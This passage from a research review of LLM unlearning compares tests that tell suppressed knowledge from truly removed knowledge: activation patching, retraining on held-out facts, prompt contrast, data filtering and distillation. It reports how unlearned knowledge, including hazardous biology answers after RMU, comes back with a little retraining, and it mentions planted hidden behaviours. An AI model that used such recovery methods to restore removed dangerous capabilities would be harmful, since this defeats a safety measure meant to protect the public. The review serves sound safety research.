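Tests on internal states can detect knowledge that never reaches the output. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models. One learned everything, one never saw the forget set and one has gone through unlearning. They feed each model the same question and answer, then copy one layer's activations from the never-trained model into the model that learned everything. If the probability of the correct answer falls, that layer normally carries some of the knowledge. They repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and compare the two falls:

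share erased at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the never-trained model's activations

Suppose at one layer the log-probability of the answer falls by 2 with the never-trained model's activations and by 0.5 with the unlearned model's. Unlearning has erased 25% of the knowledge at that layer. If the falls at another layer are 1 and 0.7, it has erased 70% there. The overall score gives more weight to layers that carry more of the knowledge, so the score here is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.7)/3, or 0.4.

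The score was about 0.15, 0.50 and 1 for models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set, respectively. It also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971. Several output measures separated them well too, and the best reached 0.947. These comparisons used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and the method needs a model never trained on the forget set, which is seldom available outside benchmarks.

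A low score shows that the knowledge still exists in a form another model can use, although the unlearned model itself may not be able to. A high score doesn't prove that the weights have lost the knowledge, because a model may store a fact without activating it on the questions tested. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, although other methods can still get the information out.

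### Retraining on other facts

Retraining can bring back knowledge that the model stores but no longer activates, but it can also teach the model the same facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model has learned to suppress the forgotten material in general, undoing that suppression for some facts should also make the rest accessible.

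They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the remaining one. The facts included the years of historical events and a version of the biology test without overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. Their measure is

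recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, when the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material through unlearning. This figure somewhat overstates recovery because guessing alone scores 25%, but most of the apparently lost knowledge did come back. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

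The method was also tested on a model known to have kept its knowledge. The model first learned invented birthdays through training that changed only the first half of its layers. It was then trained to unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored birthdays untouched. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

A model that fails this test has almost certainly kept the knowledge, if the facts are independent. Passing is strong evidence of removal but not proof. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a separate mechanism could suppress each fact, so recovering some facts wouldn't recover the others.

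The results also depend on how the model learned the facts. In another experiment, a model learned invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, and the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge more superficially than pretraining does, which makes the knowledge easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

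### Forgetting that prompts cannot reverse

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether the model also loses knowledge it should have kept. On Yi-6B, a form of gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%. This is weaker evidence of suppression than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining data contained the answers. Retraining on the retain set or on unrelated text also raised accuracy, but more slowly.

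The results for repeated unlearning matter more for prompt contrast. After a long series of requests to forget different material, some models did badly on everything, including what they should have kept. Retraining restored the lost knowledge, but rewording the prompts or adding five worked examples did not. Such a model would pass prompt-based tests of unlearning even though much of the knowledge was recoverable from its weights. Prompt contrast doesn't change the weights either, so it could easily miss that knowledge too.

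Unlearning also caused permanent loss in some cases, but usually along with lasting damage to other abilities. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which a model seemed to lose the intended material permanently and keep its other abilities.

### Whether the tests teach what they test

Feng and colleagues argue that many of these results are inconclusive because a test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors. Its accuracy then rose considerably on questions about authors it had never seen. The model had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share.

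Models also needed fewer examples to recover when retraining used the same format as unlearning. After retraining, they regained most of their accuracy when researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but often not when they compared those of the written-out answers, especially after unlearning with NPO. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information a test can add and report results in several formats.

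Their objection applies most strongly to studies that retrain on the forget set or on closely related questions. Deeb and Roger partly anticipated it. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%, so the birthdays used for retraining revealed little about the others. But this control covers only the invented birthdays. The 88% figure comes from real facts, for which a proper control would be a model of the same kind whose pretraining data left out those facts.

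The argument weakens some of the evidence that unlearning methods suppress knowledge, but it doesn't show that they remove it. Feng and colleagues also cite a case that is hard to explain by teaching alone. A model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on the biology test, and retraining it on just five examples from outside the forget set raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning.

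### What removal looks like

The clearest way to produce a model that lacks some knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on a sensitive area of biology, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and tested them with harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data, while the other version first had a trained classifier review some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training and caused no apparent loss of general ability.

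The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge written-out answers without seeing the options together. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not change the filtered models, but it quickly undid the protection in models that had learned the material and then been trained to scramble their internal states when it came up. Because the articles were unrelated to the material, the knowledge that returned must still have been in those models' weights.

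Filtering isn't possible for a model that already exists, so Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get a similar result after training. They began with a small model trained on English and Korean and an otherwise identical one trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's next-token distributions on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

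All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. When trained on Korean text, however, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues is the strongest evidence that output tests can't establish removal. On the text they used, comparing next-token probabilities could not have distinguished the model that had suppressed Korean from the one that had never learned it. Unusual prompts might still have distinguished them, because the models had learned to produce matching outputs only on the kind of text they were trained on.

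One remedy the experiment suggests is distillation, which here means training a new network to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model. The new network never contained the old knowledge, so it can learn only what those outputs pass on. With each of three unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned the lost material much more slowly, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The result was weaker when the unlearning had worked badly.

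Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the scale of the noise. Erasing more slowed relearning but made repair take more compute. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as filtered training did, using 60–80% of the compute. It also slowed relearning on Gemma 2 2B, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 5 points. The paper attributes this drop to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

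Distilling a model into a fresh network removes only what the model's output probabilities no longer reflect. It may remove hidden behaviours less well, since some models trained on the logits of AuditBench models learned the planted behaviours.

### Facts and behaviours

Prompt contrast is closest to rephrasing and repeated sampling. Like them, it can show that something is present, but failing to find it doesn't show that it is absent. For facts, a positive result can be very convincing. Suppose amplification made a model state an invented author's exact date of birth, which appeared in neither prompt. A random guess within a century would be right about once in 36,500 attempts, so unless the experimenter drew thousands of samples, the date almost certainly came from the weights.

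Behaviours differ from facts because a model can rebuild a behaviour from a description. An instruction to bring up goblins in every conversation contains all that a capable model needs to do so, whereas a question about an author's birthday doesn't contain the date. The role-play objection is therefore much more serious for behaviours than for facts.

When given a passage containing the answer, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions that they otherwise couldn't answer. Their success with the passage doesn't show that they already knew the answers. A target prompt that describes a behaviour is much like that passage.

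Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on such knowledge. This hypothesis draws on a few studies, but it fits the difference between recalling a date and following a description.

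The best retraining test, Deeb and Roger's, is also hard to adapt. It needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and they say it doesn't extend to general abilities such as coding. Behaviours pose a similar problem. If a model retrained to make puns also began to mention goblins, it might be recovering a suppressed habit or becoming more playful. Telling the two apart would require a control model without the goblin habit, as in Kane and colleagues' retraining experiments.
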